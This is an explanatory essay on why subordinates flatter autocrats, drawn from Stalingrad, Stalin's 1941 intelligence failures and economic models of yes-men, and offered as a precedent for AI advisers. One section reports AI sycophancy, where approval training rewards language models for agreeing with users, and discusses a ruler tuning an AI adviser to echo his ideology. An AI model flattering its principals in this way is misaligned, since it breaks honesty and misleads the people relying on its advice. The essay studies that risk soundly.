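# Flattering advisers to autocrats as a precedent for AI advice to extremist rulers

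## The question and the terms it needs

Autocrats learn most of what they know about their countries from subordinates who fear them and have often sent them pleasing but false reports. Historians have traced the effects of these reports in wars and famines, and political scientists have developed theories of why subordinates send them. AI systems that give advice raise the question of whether they would mislead rulers in the same way.

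The German airlift to Stalingrad shows the older problem. In late November 1942 Soviet armies encircled the German Sixth Army, about a quarter of a million men. Adolf Hitler wanted the army to stay, and asked Hermann Göring, the head of the air force, whether aircraft could keep it supplied. Göring said they could. Hours later his chief of staff, Hans Jeschonnek, told him that the calculations were wrong, because the standard supply containers held only about two-thirds of the weight the planners had assumed. In *Stalingrad*, Hayward (1997) reconstructs the decision from commanders' diaries and post-war testimony. According to this account, Göring forbade Jeschonnek to tell Hitler, telephoned Hitler to repeat the assurance, and left for Paris to visit art dealers. The High Command ordered 300 tons of supplies a day, but on 25 November the aircraft delivered 75. The Soviets eventually captured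 about 108,000 Axis soldiers, of whom about 6,000 came home.

Hayward rejects the overly simple claim that Göring tricked Hitler into it. Hitler had vowed in public to hold the city, and Jeschonnek had given him a hasty assurance two days before Göring did. Göring gave Hitler a way to dismiss objections. When Jeschonnek took his assurance back, Hitler answered that Jeschonnek's superior had promised the supplies.

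Would an AI adviser to such a ruler do what Göring did, or would it tell him that the required tonnage could not be delivered? And if it told him, would that make an ideological ruler any less dangerous? *Computer says, "war"?* (2026), an academic article on AI and decisions to go to war, describes a coming change, already visible in early form, in which existing AI-driven systems influence whether and when states fight.

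### Autocrats, flattery and the dictator's dilemma

An autocrat, or ruler for short, is a leader whom no court, election or legislature can remove or overrule in practice. *The Political Economics of Non-democracy* (Egorov and Sonin, 2026), a survey of the economic literature, uses a broader category that covers every regime where people have no regular opportunity to replace the government by voting. Many of those regimes are a standoff between factions, and a leader who has to bargain with rivals probably hears a fair amount of disagreement. An autocrat in the narrow sense need not hear any, but he can still be overthrown. The survey cites an estimate that coups deposed 205 of 303 authoritarian rulers between 1945 and 2002, so he has good reason to wonder what the people around him really think.

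Flattery means telling a superior what he wants to hear because he wants to hear it. It can be praise, as when Greek cities that held musical contests took to sending the emperor Nero every available prize for lyre playing, the skill he was proudest of. He concluded that only the Greeks really listened to music. Flattery can also be a pleasing report, like Göring's to Hitler. A wrong report given in good faith is a mistake rather than flattery, even if it pleases the superior. Jeschonnek's first assurance was as welcome to Hitler as Göring's and just as wrong, but on Hayward's account he gave it rashly and in good faith, believing that the encirclement would be brief, and tried to withdraw it once he had checked the figures.

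The story about Nero comes from the Roman biographer Suetonius by way of the economist Wintrobe (1998), in *The Dictator's Dilemma*, the book chapter that made its title phrase famous. Wintrobe argues that because a dictator can command worship, he cannot tell whether it is real. His subjects reveal less as they fear him more, so he has more to fear as his power grows.

Gehlbach, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *Is There Really a Dictator's Dilemma?*, turned this into a small formal model. Let $p$ be the probability, before anyone has heard from the public, that the ruler is popular. If he is popular, the crowd always cheers. If he is unpopular, the crowd cheers anyway with probability $q$, and $q$ rises with repression, because more people hide their views when showing them is dangerous. (The economist Timur Kuran's name for this is preference falsification: stating in public a view one does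 not hold, because of social or political pressure.) After hearing cheers, the ruler should put the probability that he is popular at

$$\frac{p}{p+(1-p)\,q}.$$

Suppose $p$ is 0.4. In a mild regime with $q$ at 0.1, cheering raises the ruler's estimate to 87%. In a harsh one with $q$ at 0.9, cheering raises it only to 43%, so he has learned almost nothing from the crowd. He must then either call out the security forces, which has drawbacks and may be unnecessary, or leave them in barracks and hope that the cheers were sincere. Romania's Nicolae Ceaușescu took the second course in late 1989. He stepped onto a balcony in Bucharest expecting applause, but the crowd jeered, and within four days he was dead. Gehlbach and colleagues accept only part of Wintrobe's conclusion, because repression also makes it easier to call out the security forces. A more repressive ruler therefore knows less but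 is not always less secure.

Later writers often use "dictator's dilemma" more broadly. In *The Dictator's Dilemma*, the mathematician Putkaradze (2024) uses it to mean that the ruler never learns the true state of his country, including harvests and arms production as well as public feeling. In this model, the ruler sees the country's real deviation from his plan minus whatever part his advisers have hidden, and he corrects only for what he sees. Putkaradze assumes for most of the analysis that the hidden part never shrinks. An adviser who suddenly became truthful would make conditions look suddenly worse, and he could explain this only by admitting to his earlier lies or by looking incompetent. The assumption is plausible, and it suggests why small lies might grow.

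The two meanings call for different kinds of evidence. An inspector with access to the granary can weigh a harvest, but he has no comparable way to measure how sincere a cheering crowd is. The wider meaning matters more for advice on war and policy, and it is what "dictator's dilemma" usually means today when the term is used without qualification.

### Three ways the truth can fail

"The ruler was misinformed" covers several different failures, and Stalingrad happens to contain all of them.

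Distorted reporting occurs when a subordinate knowingly gives a superior a false account. Göring did this when he repeated his promise after learning about the containers, and Chinese officials did it when they inflated harvest figures during the Great Leap Forward, the industrialisation drive Mao began in 1958. Filtering occurs when somebody withholds, delays or reframes true information before it reaches the ruler. Wolfram von Richthofen, who commanded the air fleet that would have to fly the supplies in, knew that it could not be done and told nearly every senior officer who would listen. He asked several times to speak to Hitler, but nobody would put his call through.

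Disbelief occurs when true information reaches the ruler and he rejects it. Kurt Zeitzler, chief of the Army General Staff, told Hitler what the commanders at the front were saying. Hitler called him too pessimistic and advised him to stop listening to defeatists. Stalin also dismissed repeated warnings before the German invasion of June 1941.

These failures need different remedies. To reduce distorted reporting, a ruler has to change what his subordinates gain by lying, or find a source that does not depend on them, such as an aerial photograph. To overcome filtering, information has to get past the gatekeepers. Richthofen, for example, already had the right answer and needed only a telephone line to deliver it. Neither remedy helps when a ruler hears the truth and dismisses it, because the obstacle is his own judgement. The same limits apply to an AI adviser. If it works from falsified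 harvest returns, it will reach false conclusions, however well it reasons. If the ruler has it on his own desk, it bypasses the gatekeepers, but he can still ignore it.

The failures also reinforce one another. Hayward thinks Hitler gave the front commanders' warnings little weight partly because he got them second-hand, from a chief of staff he considered overanxious, so the filtering made them easier to disbelieve. Richthofen seems to have been less sure that access was the problem. On 25 November he wrote in his diary that Hitler had heard everything they had to say and had decided against it.

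### Language models, approval training and sycophancy

A language model is a computer program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude are built on language models, and an AI adviser to a ruler very likely would be too. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026), a study of where flattery by language models comes from, lists at least three stages in the standard training process. Developers first train the model to predict the next word across an enormous body of writing, then train it on selected examples of instructions with good responses, and finally train it on people's preferences between answers.

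That last stage is approval training, in which a model is trained on people's judgements of its answers. The usual method is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. People choose which of two answers to the same question they prefer. Developers use many of these choices to train a second model to predict which answer a person would pick, then adjust the language model so that its answers score higher with this predictor. In the basic procedure, only the people choosing between the answers can check them against the facts. If they prefer a wrong answer because it agrees with them, it gets the higher score.

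*Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) recounts an earlier analysis of preference data from Anthropic, which makes Claude. Agreement with the user's views was among the best predictors of which answer people preferred. Both people and the models that predict their choices sometimes rated a well-written sycophantic answer above a correct one.

AI sycophancy is a language model's tendency to agree with or praise its user more than the evidence warrants. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) lists forms ranging from confirming a mistaken calculation to echoing an ideological position on a contestable question. A ruler's adviser would have many opportunities to do both. Ordinary users have already encountered the problem. *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026) recounts that in April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o,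 the model then behind ChatGPT, because it had become so flattering that it was unreliable.

The definition describes what a model does but not why, which makes sycophancy a looser notion than a courtier's flattery. Researchers also use the term inconsistently. *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models* (2025) cites two researchers who changed their term from "sycophancy" to "agreeableness bias" between drafts of a paper. Some tests count any change of answer under user pressure as sycophancy, which is surely too broad, because a model may have been unsure of its first answer. *It's Not Always Sycophancy* (2026) therefore measures how much a model's tendency to give way depends on its uncertainty.

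Researchers also disagree about whether approval training is the main cause. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* treats it as a stage that often makes sycophancy worse. *Don't Blame The Preferences* presents evidence that most sycophancy comes from the two earlier training stages and that approval training plays a secondary part.

### Ideological fanaticism

Ideological fanaticism has three parts: dogmatic certainty, hatred of an out-group, and readiness to use any means. The danger comes from their combination. A ruler who hates but is not certain can still change his mind when evidence shows he is wrong. One who is certain but hates nobody has little reason to want large numbers of people dead, and one who will not use violence is limited in the harm he can do. Each part comes in degrees, and strong conviction alone does not make someone a fanatic, since devout pacifists have it too.

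Many autocrats are not extremists. Putkaradze contrasts rulers who take power to enrich themselves and their families with ideologically driven ones who see themselves as saviours of the nation. A self-enriching ruler may well punish someone who brings bad news, because the news is unpleasant or makes him look weak, but no particular fact is off limits to him. If he believes that the copper mines earn more than they do, he overspends and loses money, so he has a selfish interest in knowing the right number.

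A fanatical ruler has that interest too, except on questions his doctrine has already answered. If the doctrine holds that collective farms outproduce private ones, a report of falling yields on collective farms contradicts the doctrine as well as disappointing the ruler, and whoever wrote it starts to look like an enemy. Some facts are in effect forbidden, which arguably handicaps fanatics in the long run.

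Fanatics also have ordinary vanity, so the contrast is easy to overstate. Hitler was clearly a fanatic, yet the motives Hayward finds for his decision on the airlift are mostly fear of public humiliation and faith in his own "iron will", and racial theory hardly figures among them. The motive closest to doctrine was the rule that armies must stand fast. Hitler had turned that rule into an article of faith after the previous winter, and commanders who questioned it were treated as "defeatists".

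### Two expectations about an AI adviser

Göring later told his friend Bruno Lörzer that he had been trapped. Hitler had said that Sixth Army was lost if the air force could not do the job, so Göring would have been blamed if he had refused. (Lörzer told this to an interviewer in 1956, so the account is secondhand and relies on both men's memories.) An AI adviser has no life, post or family to protect, no rivals, and no damaged prestige to repair with a bold promise. If fear and ambition are what distort human reports, a machine without either should give a furious ruler the same tonnage figure as a calm one. On this view, a good language model could give a dictator something most dictators never get, an adviser with no reason to lie to him.

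The opposite expectation starts from the fact that developers train these systems partly to please. A courtier learns over a career which answers bring favour. Approval training teaches a model something similar through a very large number of comparisons, without any need for fear. In their *Foreign Affairs* essay *Spirals of Delusion*, Farrell, Newman and Wallace expected AI to make dictators more dangerous. They warn, in a sentence quoted in MediaPost's *The Decline of Western Civilization Optimized*, that AI can undermine autocracies by "reinforcing their own ideologies and fantasies". A ruler may also get to decide whose approval counts, since his engineers could train the model on the judgements of party officials or on his own reactions to its answers.

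## Why subordinates tell rulers what they want to hear

Fear is clearly one reason officials deceive rulers. Göring blamed it for his answer to Hitler, and most people would give the same explanation. Economists can also derive flattery from a model without fear, using only the way a boss pays for information.

### Paying for agreement

Prendergast (1993), in *A Theory of "Yes Men"*, studied firms in which supervisors reward workers according to the supervisors' own judgement of the work. The economist Robin Hanson explains the argument in Overcoming Bias' *Why Yes Men* using a boss who needs to know some number. An employee can estimate it, and the harder he works, the smaller his error. The boss also has a rougher estimate of his own. If nobody will ever learn the true number, the boss can check the employee's answer only against that rough estimate, so he rewards the employee for coming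 close to it.

This works well as long as the employee doesn't know what the boss thinks. Both of their estimates scatter around the true figure, so the employee's best way to get close to the boss's estimate is to find the true figure. Problems start when he can learn something about the boss's estimate directly.

Suppose a provincial governor sends an official to measure the harvest, and neither man has any idea of its size beforehand (a flat prior). The official measures 100, with an error variance (average squared error) of 100, so he is typically off by about 10. The governor makes his own estimate by driving past the fields, with an error variance of 400. A clerk tells the official that the governor's estimate is 200, and the clerk's rumours have an error variance of 500. The governor docks the official's pay by the square of the gap between the report and his own estimate.

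The official should now report his best guess at the governor's estimate, which is a different thing from his best guess at the harvest. He has two clues. His own measurement suggests that the governor's estimate is around 100, with a variance of 500, because his own error (100) and the governor's (400) both lie between the two figures. The rumour suggests 200, also with a variance of 500. The clues are equally reliable, so he gives them equal weight:

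$$\frac{100/500+200/500}{1/500+1/500}=150.$$

Some of this movement is legitimate, because the governor's opinion is weak evidence about the harvest. As evidence about the harvest, the rumour has a variance of 400 + 500 = 900, nine times that of the measurement. An honest official who used everything he knew would therefore put the harvest at 110, so the other 40 is flattery.

If the clerk shows the official the governor's notebook, he knows the estimate exactly and reports 200. His measurement no longer affects his pay, so he might as well have stayed at home. The reward for careful work shrinks well before that point. Suppose he could save himself trouble by making a careless measurement, with an error variance of 400 instead of 100:

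| What the official knows of the governor's estimate | Best report after measuring 100 carefully | Expected squared gap if he measures carefully | Expected squared gap if he measures carelessly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 100 | 500 | 800 |
| A rumour that it is 200 | 150 | 250 | 308 |
| The exact figure, 200 | 200 | 0 | 0 |

He loses 300 by being careless when he knows nothing, 58 when he has the rumour, and nothing when he has the notebook. In the last case, the province probably has no true figure to distort or withhold, because nobody had a reason to produce one.

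A shrewd governor can undo part of the damage. If he understands exactly what the official is doing, he can double the report and subtract his own estimate, which leaves the official's measurement plus the error in the rumour. Combining this with his own estimate reduces his error variance from 400 to 240. An honest report would have reduced it to 80, so he gets half the benefit of an honest report. A trusting governor does worse. If his estimate really is 200 and he takes the report of 150 at face value, he concludes that the harvest is 160, when an honest report would have led him to 120. He also feels surer than he should, because the report seems to support his estimate.

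Prendergast concluded that firms may do best to give up incentive pay, since it rewards people for conforming as well as for working. A flat salary removes employees' reason to lie, but also their reason to gather information. The argument depends only on the boss being unable to check a report against the facts, so it holds even if he isn't cruel. Raters in approval training often can't check the answers they rate either.

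Hanson raises a good objection to this model, in which a boss should hide his opinion until the last possible moment and stop his subordinates from comparing notes. Real bosses of yes-men usually announce their opinions and let everyone talk. In the Overcoming Bias post, he suggests that bosses may need to display dominance, or that they may have bosses of their own, who would think badly of a manager whose staff disagreed with him.

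The second explanation fits an autocrat's ministers and governors better than the autocrat himself, because he has no boss. Dominance could well explain his own behaviour. He may also be unable to hide what he thinks. If he has published a production plan, every official knows what figure he expects. An ideological ruler has in effect announced many of his estimates before anyone measures anything. This puts the official in the harvest example in the bottom row of the table.

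Competition among ministers for a ruler's favour does not reliably lead them to expose one another's errors. Nyman and Cummins's *Yes Men in Tournaments* models employees who gather private information and compete for rank. In the model, the competition itself can turn them into yes men whose investment decisions agree too much with preconceived notions. It can also reduce their effort to collect information to zero, or raise it above the efficient level.

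*Comment on Canice Prendergast's A Theory of 'Yes Men'* (2001), from a journal of the free-market Austrian school, argues that yes-men are a much worse problem in government than in firms, because a firm run by yes-men loses money and tends to go bankrupt, while a government gets only weak feedback or none. "None" seems too strong, since governments lose wars and run out of grain. But that feedback can take years to arrive, and the ruler often hears about it from the same subordinates.

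### A contract for honesty

In *"Yes Men," Integrity, and the Optimal Design of Incentive Contracts*, Ewerhart and Schmitz (2000) replied that the trade-off between effort and honesty comes from using the wrong contract. Under the optimal contract, which they call an integrity contract, the worker makes the effort and reports truthfully, so the firm loses nothing.

A contract that does this is easy to find for the harvest example. The governor asks the official for two numbers, what he measured and what he heard about the governor's opinion, and bases the official's pay on how close their average comes to the governor's own estimate. The official's best guess at that estimate is still 150, which he can reach by truthfully reporting that he measured 100 and heard 200. The first number gives the governor an honest measurement. If the official still has too little reason to measure carefully,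 the governor can make more of his pay depend on the result.

But the official would earn just as much by claiming that he measured 150 and heard 150, or that he measured 200 and heard 100. Since honesty doesn't change his pay under this contract, the slightest suspicion that the governor would dislike seeing the number 100 is enough to make him lie. That suspicion may never arise in a firm with decent managers. It is more likely under an autocrat, because an honest official has to put in writing that the ruler's estimate is twice what he found in the fields.

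The ruler must also keep his side of the bargain by revealing his own estimate honestly once the report is in, and then paying what he promised. An employee whose firm refuses to pay can sue, but no court can make an autocrat honour a contract. Still, a ruler who expects to need honest reports for the next twenty years has some reason to build a reputation for keeping his word, and officials might come to trust him. But one outburst of anger could destroy that trust, and the contract does not work without it. Ewerhart and Schmitz seem to be right about firms, but their remedy depends on an enforceable promise, which an autocrat can hardly give.

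### Choosing people who know less

A ruler also chooses who reports to him. In *Dictators and Their Viziers* (2011), the economists Georgy Egorov and Konstantin Sonin asked why dictators so often choose badly. A vizier is a ruler's chief minister. They modeled a ruler's choice between able subordinates who might betray him and loyal ones who serve him badly. The political scientist Scott Gehlbach, in *Dictators and Their Viziers, Absent and Present*, says the paper was the first model of this loyalty–competence trade-off in autocracies.

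In outline, the game runs as follows.

1. The ruler appoints a vizier whose competence he knows. A competent vizier is better at judging how strong an enemy is.
2. An enemy appears, who may be strong or weak, and offers the vizier a reward for helping to overthrow the ruler.
3. The vizier judges the enemy's chances as well as he can and decides whether to join.
4. If the plot succeeds, the vizier collects his reward. If it fails, the ruler is still in power and decides what to do with him.

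Suppose, using invented numbers, that one enemy in three is strong. A strong enemy wins only if the vizier helps him, and a weak enemy always loses. Keeping his post is worth 10 to the vizier, the enemy offers him 40, and execution counts as a loss of 100. A vizier who cannot tell strong enemies from weak ones expects $\tfrac{1}{3}(40)-\tfrac{2}{3}(100)$, or about −53, from joining a plot, so he always stays loyal. A vizier with perfect judgement turns down the weak enemies and joins the strong ones, so the ruler falls one time in three.

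In this game, the mediocre vizier is loyal only because he cannot tell when treason is safe. An able vizier would probably do everything else better, and a secure ruler can accept the risk of hiring him. If only one enemy in fifty were strong, the added risk would be 2%, which is reasonable in return for good administration. If one in three were strong, the risk would be too high. This is why Egorov and Sonin expect weak and vulnerable dictators in particular to hire loyal mediocrities.

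Punishment makes the problem worse. Egorov and Sonin argue that a dictator cannot commit himself to sparing failed plotters' lives, even where doing so would serve him better. He may promise mercy beforehand, but any candidate for the post can foresee that once a plot has failed, a living traitor is a danger to the dictator and nobody can stop him from having the traitor killed.

The same numbers show how this affects talent. If the penalty for a failed plot were a loss of 3 instead of 100, the mediocre vizier would expect about 11 from joining, slightly more than his post is worth, and he would join every plot. The weak ones would still fail. The ruler would fall one time in three whichever vizier he appointed, so he might as well take the able one. What makes the mediocrity look safe is the certainty of execution. Egorov and Sonin give the dictator's inability to commit to milder punishment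 as one reason why democracies generally have more talented people in government. (In this example the ruler is still safer with execution and a mediocrity, so he would prefer mildness only if he valued competence enough.)

They also point out that a dictator has trouble using ordinary incentives. He may not keep his promises of reward, and he can punish a vizier's betrayal only if he survives it.

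In a newspaper column, The Moscow Times' *Why Yes Men Are So Incompetent* (2013), one of the two authors called the paper a "toy model", comparable to the simple picture of the atom in school physics. He thought it gave a rough idea of how things work, though not precise forecasts, which seems fair. The model also leaves out lying. Its minister misjudges threats in good faith, which is a mistake rather than flattery. Putkaradze connects mediocrity to flattery by asserting that weaker advisers are more likely to embellish the truth because they fear the consequences. This is plausible, but neither model demonstrates it.

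In *The Loyalty-Competence Trade-Off in Dictatorships and Outside Options for Subordinates*, Zakharov (2016) models behavior closer to flattery. A subordinate repeatedly chooses how loyal to be, and his choice determines the ruler's chance of surviving. The subordinate also has another job, such as running economic policy. As the title suggests, his loyalty depends on what he could get elsewhere. A minister whom no other ruler would employ has a strong reason to keep the present one in power, and presumably also to please him.

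Gehlbach's article previews a newer model he is developing with Zhaotian Luo and Spencer Pantoja. In Egorov and Sonin's game, the ruler always has a vizier and the threat comes from an outside enemy. In the newer model, the ruler can do without a vizier, and the vizier may try to seize power. If he succeeds, he faces the same problem with his own subordinates. Gehlbach describes three patterns. A ruler too incompetent to be confident of winning a power struggle recruits nobody. Idi Amin of Uganda had no regular right-hand man and often served as his own defence minister. More typically, a ruler picks someone neither too able nor too incompetent, as Stalin did with Vyacheslav Molotov. A highly competent ruler can risk appointing a highly competent deputy if he finds the right one, as Kemal Atatürk of Turkey did with İsmet İnönü.

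This partly supports the 2011 result, because able rulers again end up with able subordinates. It differs about the weakest rulers, who go without a deputy instead of settling for a mediocre one. The historical figures illustrate these patterns but do not test them, and a single counterexample would not refute the patterns, since Gehlbach allows for luck. Egorov and Sonin returned to the decay of autocracies in *A Theory of Degenerate Autocracy* (2023).

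### Silence in the council

When ministers meet the ruler together, what each one says also depends on the others. Kuran's concept of preference falsification applies to them as it does to crowds. Honesty usually becomes less risky as more ministers speak up, because the ruler's anger is spread among them.

Suppose ten ministers all privately believe that an invasion will fail, but each will object only after enough others have. The two boldest each need one other person to object first, the third needs two, the fourth needs three, and so on up to the tenth, who needs all nine colleagues. Nobody is willing to go first, so the ruler sees all ten endorse the plan. If one of the two boldest were slightly braver and willing to speak first, the other would follow, then the third, and so on until all ten had objected. The ruler would then hear unanimous opposition instead of unanimous support because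 of one man's courage, even though every minister's opinion of the invasion was the same.

A unanimous council is therefore weak evidence that the plan is good. Unanimity also misleads the ministers about one another's views. Each hears nine colleagues approve and may conclude that he is the only doubter, which makes speaking up seem more dangerous than it is. Staying quiet about doubts is filtering, and it becomes flattery if the ministers also praise the plan.

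The punishment does not have to be severe, although it was in Stalin's Soviet Union. According to an article on personality cults from Victoria University of Wellington, transcripts of Soviet speeches recorded "stormy and prolonged applause", and apparently nobody wanted to be the first to stop clapping. The article also cites Mao's well-known advice to the Vietnamese leader Ho Chi Minh not to trust people who told him "Long Live Ho Chi Minh". Mao evidently understood the general problem, but a ruler can understand it and still not know which of the people cheering him are sincere.

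Asking each minister separately would help, at least if the ministers believed their answers would stay private. It would remove the pressure of answering in front of the others, but the ruler would still judge each answer by his own opinion, as the governor does in Prendergast's model.

### Lies that cannot shrink

Subordinates who have lied once also have to live with the lie. Putkaradze's model follows a ruler and his adviser through years of such reports. Let $v$ be the real gap between output and the ruler's plan, negative when output falls short. Let $e$ be the part of the gap that the adviser has hidden, also negative. The ruler sees $v-e$. For a single target, the two equations are

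$$dv=\alpha(-v+e)\,dt+\sigma\,dW_t,$$

$$de=-k\,g(e,v)\,dt.$$

In the upper equation, which describes control, the ruler corrects the gap he sees at a rate $\alpha$ over each short interval $dt$, while random shocks of size $\sigma$, such as bad weather or strikes, push output up and down. In the lower equation, which describes deception, the hidden part grows at a rate set by $k$ and the function $g$. For small lies, $g$ is the size of the real gap, so the adviser hides more when conditions are worse. As the lie becomes very large, $g$ grows more slowly than the gap because the adviser has to remain believable. $g$ is never negative, which reflects the assumption that lies cannot shrink.

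Putkaradze sets $\alpha$ at 0.5 per month, assuming an order takes about two months to take effect, and $k$ at 0.05 per month. The table below shows a simplified version of the model month by month, without random shocks or the slowing of large lies. Output starts 10 below plan, and the adviser starts out honest.

| Month | Real gap | Hidden by the adviser | Gap the ruler sees |
|---|---|---|---|
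| 0 | −10.0 | 0.0 | −10.0 |
| 1 | −5.0 | 0.5 | −4.5 |
| 3 | −1.8 | 0.9 | −0.9 |
| 6 | −1.1 | 1.1 | 0.0 |
| 24 | −2.3 | 2.5 | +0.2 |
| 60 | −11.4 | 12.4 | +1.0 |

Within six months the ruler has closed almost nine-tenths of the gap, and the reports show the country exactly on plan. From then on the real gap widens by about 4.6% a month. After five years the country is worse off than when he took over, but the reports show a small surplus. Putkaradze's own simulations, which include the shocks and the slowing, follow a similar course. The gap shrinks for the first 10 to 20 months, but by 150 months it has grown to several times its original size, while the ruler thinks his government is doing a reasonable job. Putkaradze also tries a better method of control, a standard engineering controller that responds to past errors and to the rate of change, but it is unstable too.

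In the last column of the table, however, the real gap widens because the ruler sees a surplus and corrects it. The equations assume that he cuts back when output appears to be above plan as vigorously as he pushes when it appears to be below. That might make sense for a budget, but few rulers who received reports of a record grain harvest would order the farms to grow less. If the ruler corrected only the shortfalls he could see, hidden problems would go unrepaired, but his own orders would not reduce output. Some of the decline in the model therefore comes from the assumption that he cuts apparent surpluses, and not from lying alone. An actual ruler might cause a similar decline in another way, for instance by exporting a surplus that does not exist, but the equations leave that out.

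The timing also deserves little trust, because it reflects an assumption Putkaradze used to set $k$. He observes that most democracies change leaders within eight to ten years and takes this as a sign of how long a government needs to become corrupt. He then assumes that deception grows a hundredfold in eight years and calculates $k$, the monthly rate, from that. The model's result is that a dictatorship loses its early advantage by about the time that democratic governments tend to change.

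Much depends on whether lies can ever shrink. An individual adviser finds it hard to back out because a sudden turn to honesty is awkward to explain. But Putkaradze also tests a version in which a careful adviser can reduce the deception slightly while the real gap is small, so that the correction is lost among ordinary fluctuations. The system then settles down with high probability. When he adds large shocks, such as sanctions or earthquakes, some runs remain stable and others spiral out of control. He doubts that a dictator would choose such a competent adviser, citing the loyalty–competence trade-off, so his pessimism rests partly on Egorov and Sonin's argument.

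A lie can shrink in at least two other ways. One is that the ruler replaces the adviser. A new minister has no earlier reports to defend, and he has reason to reveal what his predecessor hid, since a bad starting point makes his own results look better. Autocrats dismiss ministers often enough for this to matter, though the new minister's honesty may not last, because he will soon have his own reports to protect. The other is that a disaster gives officials an excuse to correct their figures. An official who has inflated the harvest for years can use a drought to bring his numbers back down to the truth. Putkaradze assumes that advisers respond to a shock by hiding part of it, which they surely sometimes do, but if officials use shocks as excuses in this way, shocks could make their reports more accurate.

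Putkaradze matches the model to Soviet grain production from 1928 to 1940. The match shows that the equations can produce a curve of roughly the right shape, but it is weak evidence for the mechanism because many other explanations could produce one too. The period has only thirteen harvests, and the model has adjustable parts, including the point at which lies begin to slow down, which he expects to fit to the data. Forced collectivisation and a famine also occurred in those years, and either could have pushed output below plan even if every report had been accurate. Grain output measures the real gap at best. A proper test would also need the hidden part, meaning a record of what officials told Stalin each year and what they knew.

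The assumption is most convincing for a single official over a few years. Once he has falsely reported a good harvest, he cannot admit it, so next year's report has to build on the false one. The assumption is much less convincing for a whole regime over decades.

### Four separate causes

These arguments leave four causes of flattery, which often occur together but respond to different remedies.

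- Fear of punishment, including the milder fear of being the only one to object. It should ease if the ruler stops punishing bad news, or if he can ask people in private and they believe that it is private.
- Reward for agreement. Kindness does not remove it, because even a gentle boss who judges reports by his own opinion teaches people to learn that opinion. It weakens when somebody later weighs the grain and the ruler pays according to the result.
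- Selection for loyalty. A ruler who decides to welcome the truth still has the ministers he appointed when he did not, and some of them may be unable to recognise it.
- The cost of admitting an earlier lie. It can keep an official lying after the ruler has become more tolerant, but it binds only people with false reports to defend, so a newcomer is free of it for a while.

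## Stalin before the German invasion of June 1941

All four causes were present in Moscow in 1941, when the Soviet Union suffered one of the worst surprise attacks in military history. Early on 22 June, about three million Axis soldiers invaded in Operation Barbarossa. They surrounded hundreds of thousands of Soviet troops, and German aircraft destroyed much of the Soviet air force on the ground. Joseph Stalin had received accurate warnings, some of them not softened at all, and rejected them. The popular story that frightened flatterers told him no attack was coming is partly right, since the head of Soviet military intelligence did tell him something close to that.

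Steury (2006), in *What Stalin Knew*, a review of the book of that name by the former CIA officer David Murphy, cites a count of 87 separate, credible warnings in 1940 and 1941. The people who judged them credible knew how the story ended, which Stalin did not. The Russian historian Meltyukhov, in *Упущенный шанс Сталина* (Stalin's Missed Chance), adds that editors of Soviet documents have mostly published the reports that later events confirmed. Nobody can say how many mistaken ones lay beside them on Stalin's desk. (Meltyukhov also believes that Stalin was preparing an attack of his own, which most historians reject, but his point about the documents doesn't depend on that.)

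### What reached Stalin, and when

Hitler signed the plan for Barbarossa on 18 December 1940, and Soviet agents learned of it almost at once. On 29 December Soviet military intelligence officers in Berlin reported that he had ordered preparations for war with the Soviet Union and would declare it in March. Moscow asked for confirmation. On 4 January the officers replied that the information came from a secret order known to very few people, not from rumour.

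This was a remarkable success, but Meltyukhov shows that the details were wrong. The source, who had not seen the order, expected war in March or in the spring, while the plan only required preparations to be complete by 15 May. He also believed that Germany would defeat Britain first, but Hitler meant to crush the Soviet Union before the war with Britain ended. These were honest mistakes, so they count as neither distorted reporting nor filtering. The mistake about Britain probably did the most harm, because Stalin already thought that Hitler would not fight on two fronts.

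Foreign governments also warned Stalin. Welles (1941), in *Memorandum by the Acting Secretary of State (Welles) Regarding A Conversation*, recorded that he had secretly told the Soviet ambassador in Washington that the United States believed Germany was planning to attack the Soviet Union. On 20 March he told the ambassador that he had further information confirming this. Winston Churchill sent a warning in April, but the British ambassador in Moscow held it back for about two weeks.

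Stalin had grounds to suspect British warnings of a German attack, because Britain was fighting almost alone and stood to gain enormously from a war between Germany and the Soviet Union. The political scientist Cynthia Roberts writes in her review in *Roundtable XX-30* (Pons, Gorodetsky and colleagues, 2019) that he took the warnings as an attempt to provoke him into mobilising, which would force Germany to attack. Neutral observers were also unsure what to believe. In the spring of 1941 the American consul general in Cologne reported that the rumour of an attack on Russia was circulating widely (U.S. State Department, *740.0011 European War 1939/9565*). Many, perhaps most, of the people who repeated it to him added that German officials might be spreading it deliberately.

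Richard Sorge, a German journalist who spied for the Soviet Union in Tokyo, had excellent access to the German embassy there. He is the most famous of the ignored agents, and much of his fame comes from a telegram that named dawn on 22 June as the hour of attack. An officer of Russia's foreign intelligence service said in 2001 that the telegram was fabricated in the Khrushchev years. Sorge did warn of war, but Meltyukhov finds many inaccurate and contradictory statements in his published reports. Sorge's friends at the embassy repeated what they heard from Berlin, so he sometimes passed on German disinformation without knowing it.

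The evidence was easier to see on the frontier. German aircraft photographed Soviet territory, and German patrols crossed the border to scout. In April Soviet diplomats complained of about 80 such flights in about three weeks. One aircraft had come down near Rovno carrying a camera, exposed film and a map of Soviet districts. Stalin knew about the flights and ordered his forces to tolerate them. According to Steury, he hoped this restraint would show Hitler that the Soviet Union was strong but did not intend to attack.

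The warnings then became more definite. On 25 April General Tupikov, the military attaché in Berlin, wrote to Moscow that the Soviet Union was next on Germany's list of enemies and that the clash would certainly come that year. Military Review's *1941. Where was the 16th Army preparing to redeploy?* quotes the letter and notes that even he could not settle on one scenario for how the war would start. By 20 June state security was forwarding an informant's account of the German and Italian ambassadors in Moscow discussing the evacuation of staff, according to the catalogue of published documents in the Presidential Library's *June (before June 22)*. On the evening of 21 June the German soldier Alfred Liskow swam across the river Bug to tell the Red Army that the attack would begin the next morning.

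### Golikov's report of 20 March

On the day Welles confirmed his warning, Filipp Golikov, the head of military intelligence, signed a summary of what his service had learned about German plans. He set out several possible plans of attack, including one in which three army groups would advance on Leningrad, Moscow and Kiev from about 20 May. The three directions were correct, but the report assigned the German commanders to the wrong groups.

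Golikov then told Stalin that Germany would most probably attack only after beating Britain or making peace with it. He concluded that rumours and documents claiming war was inevitable that spring should be treated as disinformation from British or perhaps even German intelligence.

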